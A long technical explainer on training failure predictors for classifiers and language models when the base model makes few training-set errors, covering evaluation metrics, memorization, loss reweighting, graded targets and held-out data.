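# Training a failure predictor when the model makes almost no errors on its training data

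## What a failure predictor learns from, and why training data contains so few mistakes

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely another model is to be wrong on a given input. It belongs to a line of work dating back to the 1950s on classification with a reject option, where a system may decline to answer and pass the case to a person or a backup. Its applications now extend well beyond classification. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a small classifier uses the internal activations of a robot's control model to predict the type of failure, which helps an operator choose whether to stop the robot, retry or hand over to a human. The monitors in *StopLoss* (2026) track a software agent as it works and predict whether the run will fail, so that runs likely to fail can be ended early.

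The model whose mistakes are to be predicted is the base model. Most failure predictors come from the same two-stage recipe. The first stage is ordinary training of the base model. The second has three steps:

1. Freeze the base model, so that its answers no longer change.
2. Run it on a set of labelled examples, and give each example a new label: 1 if the base model is wrong, 0 if it is right.
3. Fit the failure predictor to these new labels. Its evidence may be the input itself, the base model's internal features or its output probabilities.

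An example with the label 1 is a positive. Some papers score confidence instead, so a high number means "probably right" and the scores have to be reversed. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) uses a support vector machine, a standard two-way classifier, as the predictor. Its inputs are the features from the network's last hidden layer and the network's sorted output probabilities. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) attaches a small network called ConfidNet to the last hidden layer. It replaces the labels 0 and 1 with a finer target, the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer, which tends to be low when the model is wrong.

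The recipe doesn't specify which labelled examples to use in step 2. The obvious candidate is the base model's own training data, which is already labelled and usually plentiful. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026), which studies a model that outlines tumours in scans, takes some of its failure labels from that model's training data. But a large network makes the fewest mistakes on the data it was trained on.

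### Scoring a failure predictor

A classifier already provides a crude failure predictor. Its last operation is normally a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities over the possible classes. The largest of these is the maximum class probability, the model's own probability for its chosen answer, and one minus that number serves as a failure score that takes almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the baseline for the field. They found the maximum class probability misleading as a probability because it averaged 86% on the handwritten digits their network misclassified. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, since right answers usually had even higher values.

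Papers on this topic often use two measures of ranking. AUROC is the chance that a random error gets a higher failure score than a random correct case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as positives. A common way to compute it is to rank the cases from highest to lowest failure score, calculate the share of errors among the cases up to and including each error, and average those shares.

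Take ten invented predictions, two of them wrong:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Failure score | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Base model | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |

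Two errors and eight correct cases form 16 pairs. The first error outranks all eight correct cases and the second outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The share of errors among the cases ranked so far is 1/1 at the first error and 2/4 at the second, so AUPR-Error is their average, 0.75. Random scores would give an AUPR-Error of roughly 0.2, the error rate.

Now suppose the base model is better, so that there are the same two errors but ten copies of every correct case. AUROC stays at 0.875, but AUPR-Error drops to about 0.55 because twenty correct cases now rank ahead of the second error. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that AUPR-Error can also rise simply because the base model got worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures show the effect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the baseline had an AUROC of 93% and an AUPR-Error of 43%, where random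 scores would give 5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AUROC was lower, at 87%, and AUPR-Error was higher, at 62%, but random scores would give 21%. AUPR-Error is therefore best used only to compare failure predictors for the same base model on the same test data.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that AUPR-Error can also make a predictor that catches only the easy errors look better than it is. If the second error in the table had a maximum class probability of 0.995, it would come last in the list. AUROC would fall to 0.5, while AUPR-Error would still be 0.6.

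Confident errors like these are the reason to train a failure predictor. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still treat maximum class probability as the standard baseline and report that other scores computed from the network's final outputs do not consistently beat it. They also show that in one image classifier with 768 internal features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves the maximum class probability the same, to a first approximation. A predictor with access to the features can use information that the baseline discards, though the gains tend to be modest. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised AUPR-Error from 45.4% to 49.9% and AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1%.

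When the base model is an agent rather than a classifier, the failure predictor needs a different baseline. *StopLoss* uses the number of steps taken so far, which ranks failures about as well as chance. After five steps, its main trained monitor reached AUROCs of 0.642 and 0.645 on two sets of software tasks, compared with 0.494 and 0.450 for the same monitor before training.

### Why a large network makes few errors on its training data

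In learning theory, a model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true risk is its chance of being wrong on a new example from the same source. For large networks the two can differ greatly. A failure predictor fitted to the training data therefore learns from examples where the model's error rate is the training error, but has to work on new examples, where the expected error rate is the true risk.

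*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration that a network can fit its training data even when the labels are random. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network with 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it classified 100% of them and 89% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance level. A larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each.

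The experiment shows that overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples, can memorize, meaning that they can fit a label that nothing else in the data would let them predict. The network still scored 100% on its training data with two of the usual safeguards against overfitting, randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights. In the same experiments, a plain three-layer network was right on every training image but on only 53% of test images. If it were the base model, it would be wrong almost half the time in use, yet its training data would give the failure predictor no errors to learn from.

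Researchers still disagree about why such networks do so well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, to good performance. We don't need to settle this question for failure prediction, because the networks' close fit to their training data is enough to explain the shortage of errors.

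With real labels, the gap between training and validation error is smaller than with random ones, but still large. Corbière and colleagues used a VGG-16 as their base model for CIFAR-100, and it misclassified 4.44% of its training images and 34.04% of its validation images. Their follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), lists the number of errors available in training as a limitation of the method. DeVries and Taylor had already run into the same problem in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), with a network that learned its task and its confidence together. Once the network classified every training example correctly, it began to assign low confidence to examples that should have been easy, and its confidence estimates quickly deteriorated.

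The missing errors are in a sense still there, hidden by memorization. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much an example owes to its own presence in the training set:

memorization = P(correct when trained with the example) − P(correct when trained without it)

They estimated this by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more, meaning that leaving such an example out of training would raise the chance of a mistake on it by at least 30 percentage points.

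This applies less to a model that sees each example at most once, as large language models often do in their initial training on internet text. Later training can still open a gap between performance on training tasks and on held-out tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model was trained to write machine-checked programs for about 13 passes over its tasks, and its average reward on held-out tasks fell below its reward on the training tasks.

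### The correct cases are unrepresentative too

Even if the training data contained enough errors, the examples labelled 0 would be a problem, because a network represents examples it has memorized differently from new ones.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how tightly examples cluster by class in the last hidden layer. They divided the average squared distance of examples from their class centre by the spread of the class centres. As they trained a network on CIFAR-10 past zero training error, this ratio headed towards zero for training images, with each class shrinking almost to a point, but not for test images. A failure predictor fitted to the training images would therefore learn from correct answers that all lie close to a class centre, and might well flag as an error a new image that lies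 further out but that the base model gets right. Hui and colleagues did not test failure predictors, so this is an inference from the geometry, but it seems fairly safe.

The output probabilities have a similar problem. Hui and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.99999 for the recorded label. Probabilities that close to 1 give a failure predictor little to learn from. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, found that confidence estimates for a network's highest-confidence answers become distorted late in training, and that earlier snapshots of the same network give better estimates.

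A simpler predictor on top of the same features is unlikely to help, because the features themselves already reflect memorization. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer, using features from a network trained on all the data, their method could no longer detect which examples were memorized. Most of the memorization had happened in the layers before the final one.

How much this matters varies. Some of Hui and colleagues' networks kept a noticeable spread even on training images, and larger training sets weakened the collapse. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) examines how the error in an object detector's confidence varies with object size, and finds a very similar, though not identical, pattern on training and validation images. The training images also supplied about 860,000 detections, compared with 37,000 from the validation images. It is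 worth checking how much the results on training and validation data differ before giving up on training data.

### Which kinds of mistake are missing

The errors that do survive in the training data are also of the wrong kinds. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, sorts mistakes by what would have to change to remove them:

- A *mislabelling error* comes from a wrong label in the training data, which the model reproduces.
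- A *representation error* occurs when no classifier the algorithm could learn from its features fits the training data. The features may lack a distinction that matters, or the class of models may be too simple.
- A *learner error* occurs when a classifier that fits was available and the algorithm returned another, because the optimization fell short or because a penalty in the objective favoured a worse fit.
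- A *boundary error* is a mistake on an example outside the training set that disappears once the example, correctly labelled, joins the training set.

Meek proves that errors on training examples can only come from the first three sources. If some training label is wrong, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, either the algorithm missed a learnable classifier that fits them all, or no such classifier exists. Boundary errors are excluded because, by definition, they concern examples the model has not trained on.

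A large network that can fit any labelling has few representation errors in Meek's sense, and if its training error reaches zero, it also has few learner errors. Most of its mistakes on new inputs should then be boundary errors, the one kind its training data cannot provide examples of. Feldman and Zhang's memorization score is close to a graded version of Meek's test, and the high scores on ImageNet suggest such errors are common.

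Meek judges a prediction against the truth, but step 2 of the recipe can only compare it with the recorded label, which may be wrong. If the network has memorized a wrong label, the example counts as correct, and if it gives the right answer instead, the example counts as an error. When genuine errors are rare, these false errors could make up a good part of the positives. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives some reason for concern, because the most confident "errors" of its image classifier turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous pictures.

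Meek's categories of mistakes assume a fixed set of possible inputs, but inputs change in use, as when a camera gets dirty or a classifier trained on photographs is given drawings. Shin and Kim test failure prediction on several such changes to ImageNet, including blur and other artificial corruptions, artistic renditions, and natural photographs chosen because classifiers misclassify them. Their detector adds a measure of how unusual an input's features are for its predicted class, and its largest improvement over maximum class probability was on the natural changes. Mistakes caused by changed inputs need a separate category because adding one blurred picture to the training set may correct the prediction for that picture but not for the others. Held-out data from the original source will not contain these mistakes unless the change was already present when the data was collected.

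## Counting the errors and making a few of them go further

The number of positives available to a failure predictor is the number of labelled examples multiplied by the base model's error rate on them. For a training set of 50,000 examples this gives:

| Training error | Positives | Per class (10 classes) | Per class (100 classes) | Per confusion (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
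| 1% | 500 | 50 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 28 |

A confusion pairs a true class with a wrong answer, such as a cat classified as a dog. Ten classes allow 90 confusions. A hundred classes allow 9,900, so even 2,500 errors could cover only about a quarter of them. The table shows averages, but real errors are spread unevenly, so a few confusions may have a decent number of examples while many have none.

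Error rates near the top of the table do occur. In *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a failure predictor for a model that estimates distances from a single photograph. On the training data, 99.8% of that model's predictions counted as correct, leaving about one error for every 500 correct predictions.

Having few errors also makes testing harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* sorts robot failures into types and repeatedly merges the two smallest until every type holds at least 5% of the failures. On one set of tasks, the smallest types after merging still had only 6 to 16 failures, so a single failure could change a type's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points. The study left those tasks out of its per-type results.

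### What happens when correct cases dominate

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, applied the usual method to ImageNet. Their base model was a vision transformer (ViT), a large image classifier with 83.9% accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. They fine-tuned another copy of the network as the failure predictor, using one pass over the 1.2 million training images. The loss was cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

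On the validation images, the predictor labeled 99.99% of the base model's correct answers as trustworthy but flagged only 0.02% of the wrong ones, or one or two out of about 8,050. Its AUROC was 51.62%, barely better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues blame the large majority of correct predictions and the difficulty of distinguishing errors from correct cases in such varied photographs. The absolute number of errors may not have been the main problem. If the base model had misclassified just 1% of its training images, the predictor would have had 12,000 errors to learn from. One pass at a low learning rate may also have been too little training.

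When a predictor flags almost nothing, moving its threshold can help only if its scores are informative. Luo and colleagues also report results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the base model was wrong on 90 of 10,000 test images (0.9%). A ConfidNet predictor flagged none of the 90 errors at its default threshold, yet its AUROC was 98.82%, slightly better than the 98.63% for maximum class probability. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correct answers, the same predictor flags 87 of the 90 errors without retraining, along with about 500 false alarms. The equivalent threshold for the ImageNet predictor flags 7% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers, so moving the threshold doesn't help there.

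### Class weights and balanced batches

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on every error by a weight *w*. A close relative is to build training batches that contain as many errors as correct cases, which has the same effect on average as a large weight. We can work out what this does to an ideal predictor. If the base model is wrong with probability *p* on inputs of some kind, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the predictor's output is

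q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a class weight of 20, a true risk of 2% becomes a score of 29%, and a true risk of 10% becomes 69%. All the scores rise, but their order stays the same, and so does AUROC. For a predictor with enough data and flexibility, adding a class weight therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold.

Luo and colleagues tried a range of weights on ImageNet, and the results look very much like this:

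| Weight on errors | Correct answers trusted | Errors flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.62% |
| 5 | 97.86% | 2.98% | 52.09% |
| 10 | 46.04% | 55.52% | 51.48% |
| 15 | 5.06% | 94.52% | 50.77% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.52% | 51.53% |

The predictor went from trusting nearly everything to flagging nearly everything, and at no point could it tell the two groups apart.

Real predictors have limited data and training time, so weights can also change the ranking. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes earlier work in which the majority class dominated the first training updates, and weights might counteract that. In another of Luo and colleagues' experiments, a class-balanced loss, which sets the weights from the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, raised AUROC to 65.56%, although the predictor still flagged under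 1% of errors. But Qu and colleagues found that reweighting a ConfidNet predictor on MNIST lowered its AUPR-Error from 45.89% to 31.67%, and resampling lowered it to 33.57%. On CIFAR-10, where errors are more common, neither made much difference. I suspect the heavy weights made the MNIST predictor fit the peculiarities of a handful of digits, though the experiment does not test this.

Recent work still uses weights, mostly where errors are fairly common. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives errors a weight of 3 when training a predictor of faulty reasoning steps, 26% of which are wrong. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, predict the failures of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. CLIP had no training on the labels of these tasks and is wrong on 37% of images on average across 13 datasets, so errors are plentiful. Their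 weight is

w = log(1 + correct cases in the batch / errors in the batch)

This weighting emphasizes errors much less than full balancing does. If 1% of a batch are errors, each error gets a weight of 4.6, while full balancing would need 99. The weighting raised AUROC from 97.7% to 98.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.6% to 89.5% on ImageNet.

The choice of inputs mattered far more in the same study. A predictor given only CLIP's representation of the image had an AUROC of 78.7% on ImageNet, below the maximum-probability baseline's 80.8%. Adding a representation of the class CLIP predicted raised it to 88.8%. Luo and colleagues' predictor also used only the image, so missing information, rather than imbalance, may have caused some of its difficulty.

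### Losses that concentrate on hard or rare cases

Focal loss weights each example separately, multiplying its cross-entropy by (1 − r)^γ, where *r* is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. With the usual γ = 2, an example with r = 0.99 keeps only a ten-thousandth of its loss, while one with r = 0.5 keeps a quarter. Easy correct cases therefore contribute almost nothing to training. The results are disappointing. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 52.38%, with 1.35% of errors flagged.

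Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, adapted the idea to ConfidNet's graded targets. They start from the squared difference between the predicted and the target uncertainty, and multiply it by

(1 − share of training examples with a similar target)^γ

Since most targets are close to zero uncertainty, this reduces their weight. γ is set to 1 / (12 × the variance of the targets), which equals 1 when the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grows as they get closer together.

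Much of the benefit again seems to come from a better threshold. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, balanced accuracy (the average of the predictor's accuracy on errors and its accuracy on correct cases) rose from 65.16% to 81.09%, but AUROC rose only from 87.99% to 88.36%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose more, from 85.60% to 89.09%. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, the method did slightly worse than plain ConfidNet on AUPR-Error, scoring 43.03% against 45.89% on MNIST and 49.79% against 49.94% on CIFAR-10.

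The steep slope loss is Luo and colleagues' own proposal. Let *s* be the predictor's raw score, with high values meaning likely failure. The loss is

- for a correct case: exp(a·s / (1 + |s|)) − exp(−a)
- for an error: exp(−b·s / (1 + |s|)) − exp(−b)

The fraction s / (1 + |s|) always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss falls towards zero as the score moves in the right direction and stays bounded as it moves in the wrong one. Cross-entropy, by contrast, can grow without limit. The constants *a* and *b* set the steepness of the loss for the two groups. The ViT predictor uses a = 1 and b = 3, which gives a maximum loss of about 20 for a miss and about 2.4 for a false alarm.

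On ImageNet this loss raised AUROC to 73.68%. The predictor flagged 38.27% of errors and trusted 87.52% of correct answers, or roughly 3,100 errors caught and 5,200 false alarms. It is not clear why the loss improved the ranking when plain weights of up to 20 did not. The ceiling limits the influence of any single odd example. The gradients were also about twice as large as with cross-entropy, which could matter in such a short training run.

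Luo and colleagues give no maximum class probability baseline for ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that training the predictor was worthwhile. Lafon and colleagues report 80.8% for CLIP, which is a different base model, but their figure suggests that the baseline could be hard to beat. The published AUPR-Error of 10.26% is best ignored. Random scores would give 16.1%, the error rate, and an AUROC of 73.68% at that error rate requires an AUPR-Error above 20%. The published figure probably comes from a reversed ranking. On CIFAR-10, the steep slope loss raised the share of errors flagged from 0% to 28%, but raised AUROC only from 92.12% to 92.22%.

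### Graded targets

With weights, every correct case still has the same label, zero. ConfidNet's target, the probability that the base model gives to the true class, distinguishes between them. If that probability is above one half, the answer must be right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. An image that the base model gets right with a probability of 0.55 was nearly an error. The predictor can learn this from the graded target, but not from a right/wrong label, which is the same for that image as for one with a probability of 0.999.

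In a comparison by Corbière and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this graded target gave an AUPR-Error of 49.94%, against 47.95% for right/wrong labels with cross-entropy, 47.76% with focal loss and 44.04% with a loss that directly penalizes errors ranked below correct cases. Its lead over cross-entropy was smaller on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at 50.72% against 50.00%. They suggest that the finer information in the graded target helps most when there are very few errors.

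Lafon and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP. On ImageNet, right/wrong labels gave an AUROC of 88.6%, and a graded target gave 84.8%. The two findings are compatible if graded targets mainly make up for a shortage of errors, because CLIP makes many errors. But both comparisons also changed the loss function, so neither isolates the effect of the target. Graded targets also need some spread in the base model's probabilities, and long training can remove most of that spread, as it did in Hui and colleagues' networks.

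A language model can give different answers to the same question, which allows another kind of graded target. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sample ten answers to each question and use the share that are wrong as the target. A question whose single most likely answer is right can still produce several wrong answers in ten, so this method finds some mistakes that a single label would hide. Across three question-answering datasets and five models, the change in AUROC ranged from nothing to about 5 points, with the largest gain from 60.13% to 65.48%.

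The target may also affect which mistakes a predictor catches. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the base model from intermediate points in each solution to see how often it still reached the right answer. Some solutions were near misses that stayed recoverable throughout, while others became practically unrecoverable at some step.

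With the larger of the two base models, a predictor trained on right/wrong labels missed 47% of the near misses and 81% of the solutions that had become unrecoverable partway. It gave the near miss the higher failure score in 76% of pairs, compared with 40% for a predictor trained on the success rates of the restarts. The two predictors also differed in other ways, including their training schedules, so the training targets may not fully explain the difference. But a predictor's overall score is clearly a poor guide to which failures it will miss.

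### Training on batches with different error rates

Qu and colleagues use meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model to cope with conditions other than those it is currently learning from. To deal with imbalance, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw an ordinary batch from one part of the training data, with errors as rare as usual.
2. Draw a test batch from another part, with a share of errors picked at random between 0% and 100%.
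3. Take a trial step that reduces the loss on the ordinary batch, and measure the loss on the test batch after that step.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them to reduce both losses together.

In symbols, with φ for the predictor's parameters and α for the size of the trial step, the quantity to minimize is

L_ordinary(φ) + L_test(φ − α∇L_ordinary(φ))

The second term favours steps that remain useful when the error rate changes. Every other round does the same with groups of images that differ in visual style.

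The full method raised AUROC from 73.68% to 78.60% when added to the steep slope loss on ImageNet. When added to ConfidNet, it raised AUPR-Error from 45.89% to 47.05% on MNIST, where reweighting had hurt performance badly, and from 49.94% to 50.30% on CIFAR-10. For the distance-estimating model, with its 0.2% error rate, AUROC rose only from 89.5% to 89.8% on test images from the original dataset, but from 40.0% to 60.1% on street scenes from another dataset. Varying the error rate alone raised AUROC on those street scenes to 50.9%, so much of the gain came from varying the images.

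In each pass, the method draws the errors for its test batches from about a fifth of the training data. If the whole set contains 50 errors, about ten are available per pass, and any test batch with more errors than that has to repeat some.

### Why twenty errors remain twenty errors

Of these methods, only sampling several answers to the same question gives the predictor more errors to learn from. If the base model makes 20 errors on 50,000 training examples, fully balanced batches repeat each error about 2,500 times for every pass over the correct cases, and a large network could easily memorize all 20.

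Weighting also can't make up for a kind of mistake that is absent from the sample, because there are no examples to weight. If some kind makes up 5% of the base model's errors, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 errors contains no example of it. A random sample of 500 would contain about 25. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) attaches an uncertainty estimate to each detection score. That could help show where a predictor has little evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing cases.

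Even this calculation is optimistic, because training-set errors are not a random sample of the errors the base model will make in use. They exclude Meek's boundary errors, and the rest are probably mostly wrong labels and examples the network could not learn. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 labels are wrong and the base model has memorized 450 of these 500. If it gives the true answer on the other 50, they alone would produce a training error of 0.1%. This argument is based on how such networks fit their data, not on measurements, and the proportions will vary between datasets.

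False positives of this sort matter less when real errors are plentiful. Subhnil and colleagues' automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong, for instance when the model wrote "true" and the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed their reported results by at most about two percentage points, because they had many thousands of wrong solutions. With only 20 positives, a few bad labels could change the predictor completely, and weighting positives a hundredfold gives the bad labels the same extra weight as the real errors. Focal loss may be worse still, since it leaves nearly full weight on examples the predictor keeps getting wrong.

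*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors of wrong labels tend to give low trust scores to examples from rare classes as well, unless the scores are first calibrated (adjusted to match observed frequencies). Automatic cleaning with an uncalibrated detector could therefore remove the difficult but correctly labelled examples that are most useful for training a failure predictor. With only 20 errors, it is easier for a person to check each one.

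## Setting labelled data aside or collecting fresh outcomes

The simplest source of new errors is labelled data that the base model has never trained on. On such held-out data the base model makes natural errors at roughly the rate it will make them in use, and memorization doesn't inflate its correct answers. The procedure is:

1. Before any training, divide the labelled data at random into three parts.
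2. Train the base model on the first part.
3. Use the second part to collect its mistakes and fit the failure predictor, as in the usual recipe.
4. Test the failure predictor on the third part, alongside the maximum class probability.

The third part is necessary because a failure predictor can memorize its training examples, just as the base model can. Choosing settings such as the predictor's size or which layer's features it uses also requires separate data, usually held out from the second part.

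A random division can split groups of related examples, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient. If one frame is in the first part and its near-identical neighbour is in the second, the base model has in effect trained on both. Each group should therefore go entirely into one part.

### Validation data that has already been used

The validation set that most projects already have can be a biased source of training data for the failure predictor, because the base model's developers have often used it for early stopping. Early stopping means saving a snapshot of the network after each pass over the training data and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Although the network never trained on the validation examples, this selection favours a snapshot that happened to get them right.

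Suppose 20 snapshots each have a true risk of 5% and are tested on the same 5,000 validation examples. Each should make about 250 errors, give or take 15. If they erred independently, the best of the 20 would make only about 220. The 30 missing errors would mostly be on borderline cases, which one snapshot gets wrong and another gets right.

Snapshots from the same training run share many of their errors, so the real loss is probably smaller, and it is much less serious than the loss from training on the data. But the loss grows with the number of alternatives compared, and choosing a learning rate or an architecture by validation error has the same effect. If labelled data is scarce, a validation set used for only a few such choices may still be good enough to train a failure predictor, but the final test should use data that played no part in training or model selection.

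### Training set against validation set

Corbière and colleagues compared the two options by training ConfidNet once on the base model's training set and once on a validation set with 10% of the data. The table shows AUPR-Error in percent, averaged over five runs. The figures come from their follow-up paper and differ somewhat from those in the original paper.

| Dataset and base model | Maximum class probability | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, validation set |
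|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network with one hidden layer | 47.25 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.08 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.20 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

Training the predictor on the held-out validation set gave worse results in four of the five cases. On MNIST and SVHN, the resulting predictor performed worse than the maximum class probability.

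Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors. Their MNIST models were right on more than 97% of both the training and the validation images, so a tenth of the data contained few mistakes. At the small convolutional network's test error rate of 0.9%, 6,000 validation images would contain about 54 errors, and the remaining 54,000 images nearly 500. The error rate on the training images was probably somewhat lower, but they probably still contained more errors than the validation images. These networks also seem to have memorized little, so their errors on the training set may have been fairly similar to their errors on new images. If so, holding data out mainly gives the predictor less to learn from.

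A validation set with a share *v* of the data contains more errors than the training set only if

validation error rate / training error rate > (1 − v) / v

For a 10% split, the right-hand side is 9. The CIFAR-100 model comes close with a ratio of 7.7, since its error rate is 34.04% on the validation set and 4.44% on the training set. This gives about 1,700 errors in 5,000 validation images and about 2,000 in 45,000 training images. The validation set also had only 3,300 correct cases, compared with 43,000 in the training set. The two predictors still did equally well, since the difference of 0.27 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

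This suggests, but doesn't prove, that each held-out error was more informative than a training-set error. The held-out correct cases were also more representative, and the proportion of errors was closer to the proportion at test time. Either difference could have made up for the smaller number of examples. A cleaner experiment would train ConfidNet on 1,700 errors and 3,300 correct cases from the training set.

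The original paper also compares the training and validation sets on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the base model assigns a class to every pixel. Corbière and colleagues got an AUPR-Error of 50.28% with the training set and 50.15% with the validation set, both above the baseline's 48.53%. Every pixel counts as an example, so even a small set of images contains many errors. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so there are far fewer independent errors, but there were apparently enough to train the predictor.

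### How much data to set aside

A larger validation set would contain more errors, but Corbière and colleagues decided against one because it would have made the base model worse. As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose there are 50,000 labelled examples and a base model trained on all of them would have a 5% error rate. Suppose also that its error rate is proportional to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of training examples, although real learning curves vary.

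| Share held out | Base model's error rate | Errors for the predictor | Share of errors it must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 128 | 51% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 264 | 53% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 559 | 55% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 1,768 | 65% |

The last column compares each split with the alternative of training the base model on everything and relying on the maximum class probability. Suppose the baseline catches half of the errors when the system hands 10% of cases to a person. Then 2.5% of all predictions are wrong and go unnoticed. With 20% of the data held out, the base model makes more errors, so the failure predictor has to catch 55% of them, with the same number of cases handed over, to get back to 2.5%. (Both options also need test data, which the table ignores.)

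Trained predictors often improve on the baseline only modestly, so the gain may justify holding out 10% or 20% of the data, but probably not half. Retraining the base model on all the data afterwards would recover its accuracy, but the predictor would have learned from the errors and internal features of a different network.

This method works on very accurate base models only when labelled data is abundant. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, it takes 500,000 held-out examples to collect 500 errors.

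### Fresh answers from language models

For some base models, developers can generate new outcomes without giving up any training data. For example, they can ask a language model questions it wasn't trained on, grade the answers, and fit the failure predictor to the grades. This takes computing time and grading effort but doesn't weaken the base model.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, were early to do this on a large scale. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and used the share that were right as a graded target. They then fine-tuned the 52-billion-parameter model, with an extra output for the score, to predict this share from the question alone. In a second version, the training data also included outcomes from three other tasks. The AUROCs were:

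| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia could somewhat rank questions from other tasks, but training on outcomes from the task itself usually helped a great deal. More varied training data also improved predictions on GSM8K, even though neither predictor had trained on it.

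It can be hard to know whether a question is new to a language model, because these models train on much of the internet. If the question and its answer were in the training data, the model may answer from memory, and the outcome is then no fresher than one from a training set. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a set of programming problems by splitting them according to each model's release date.

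The number of answers needed depends heavily on the type of predictor. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest predictor possible. They recorded the base model's internal features at the end of each question, averaged them separately for questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and scored new questions by their position along the line connecting the two averages. They set aside 10,000 trivia questions just to choose which layer's features to use.

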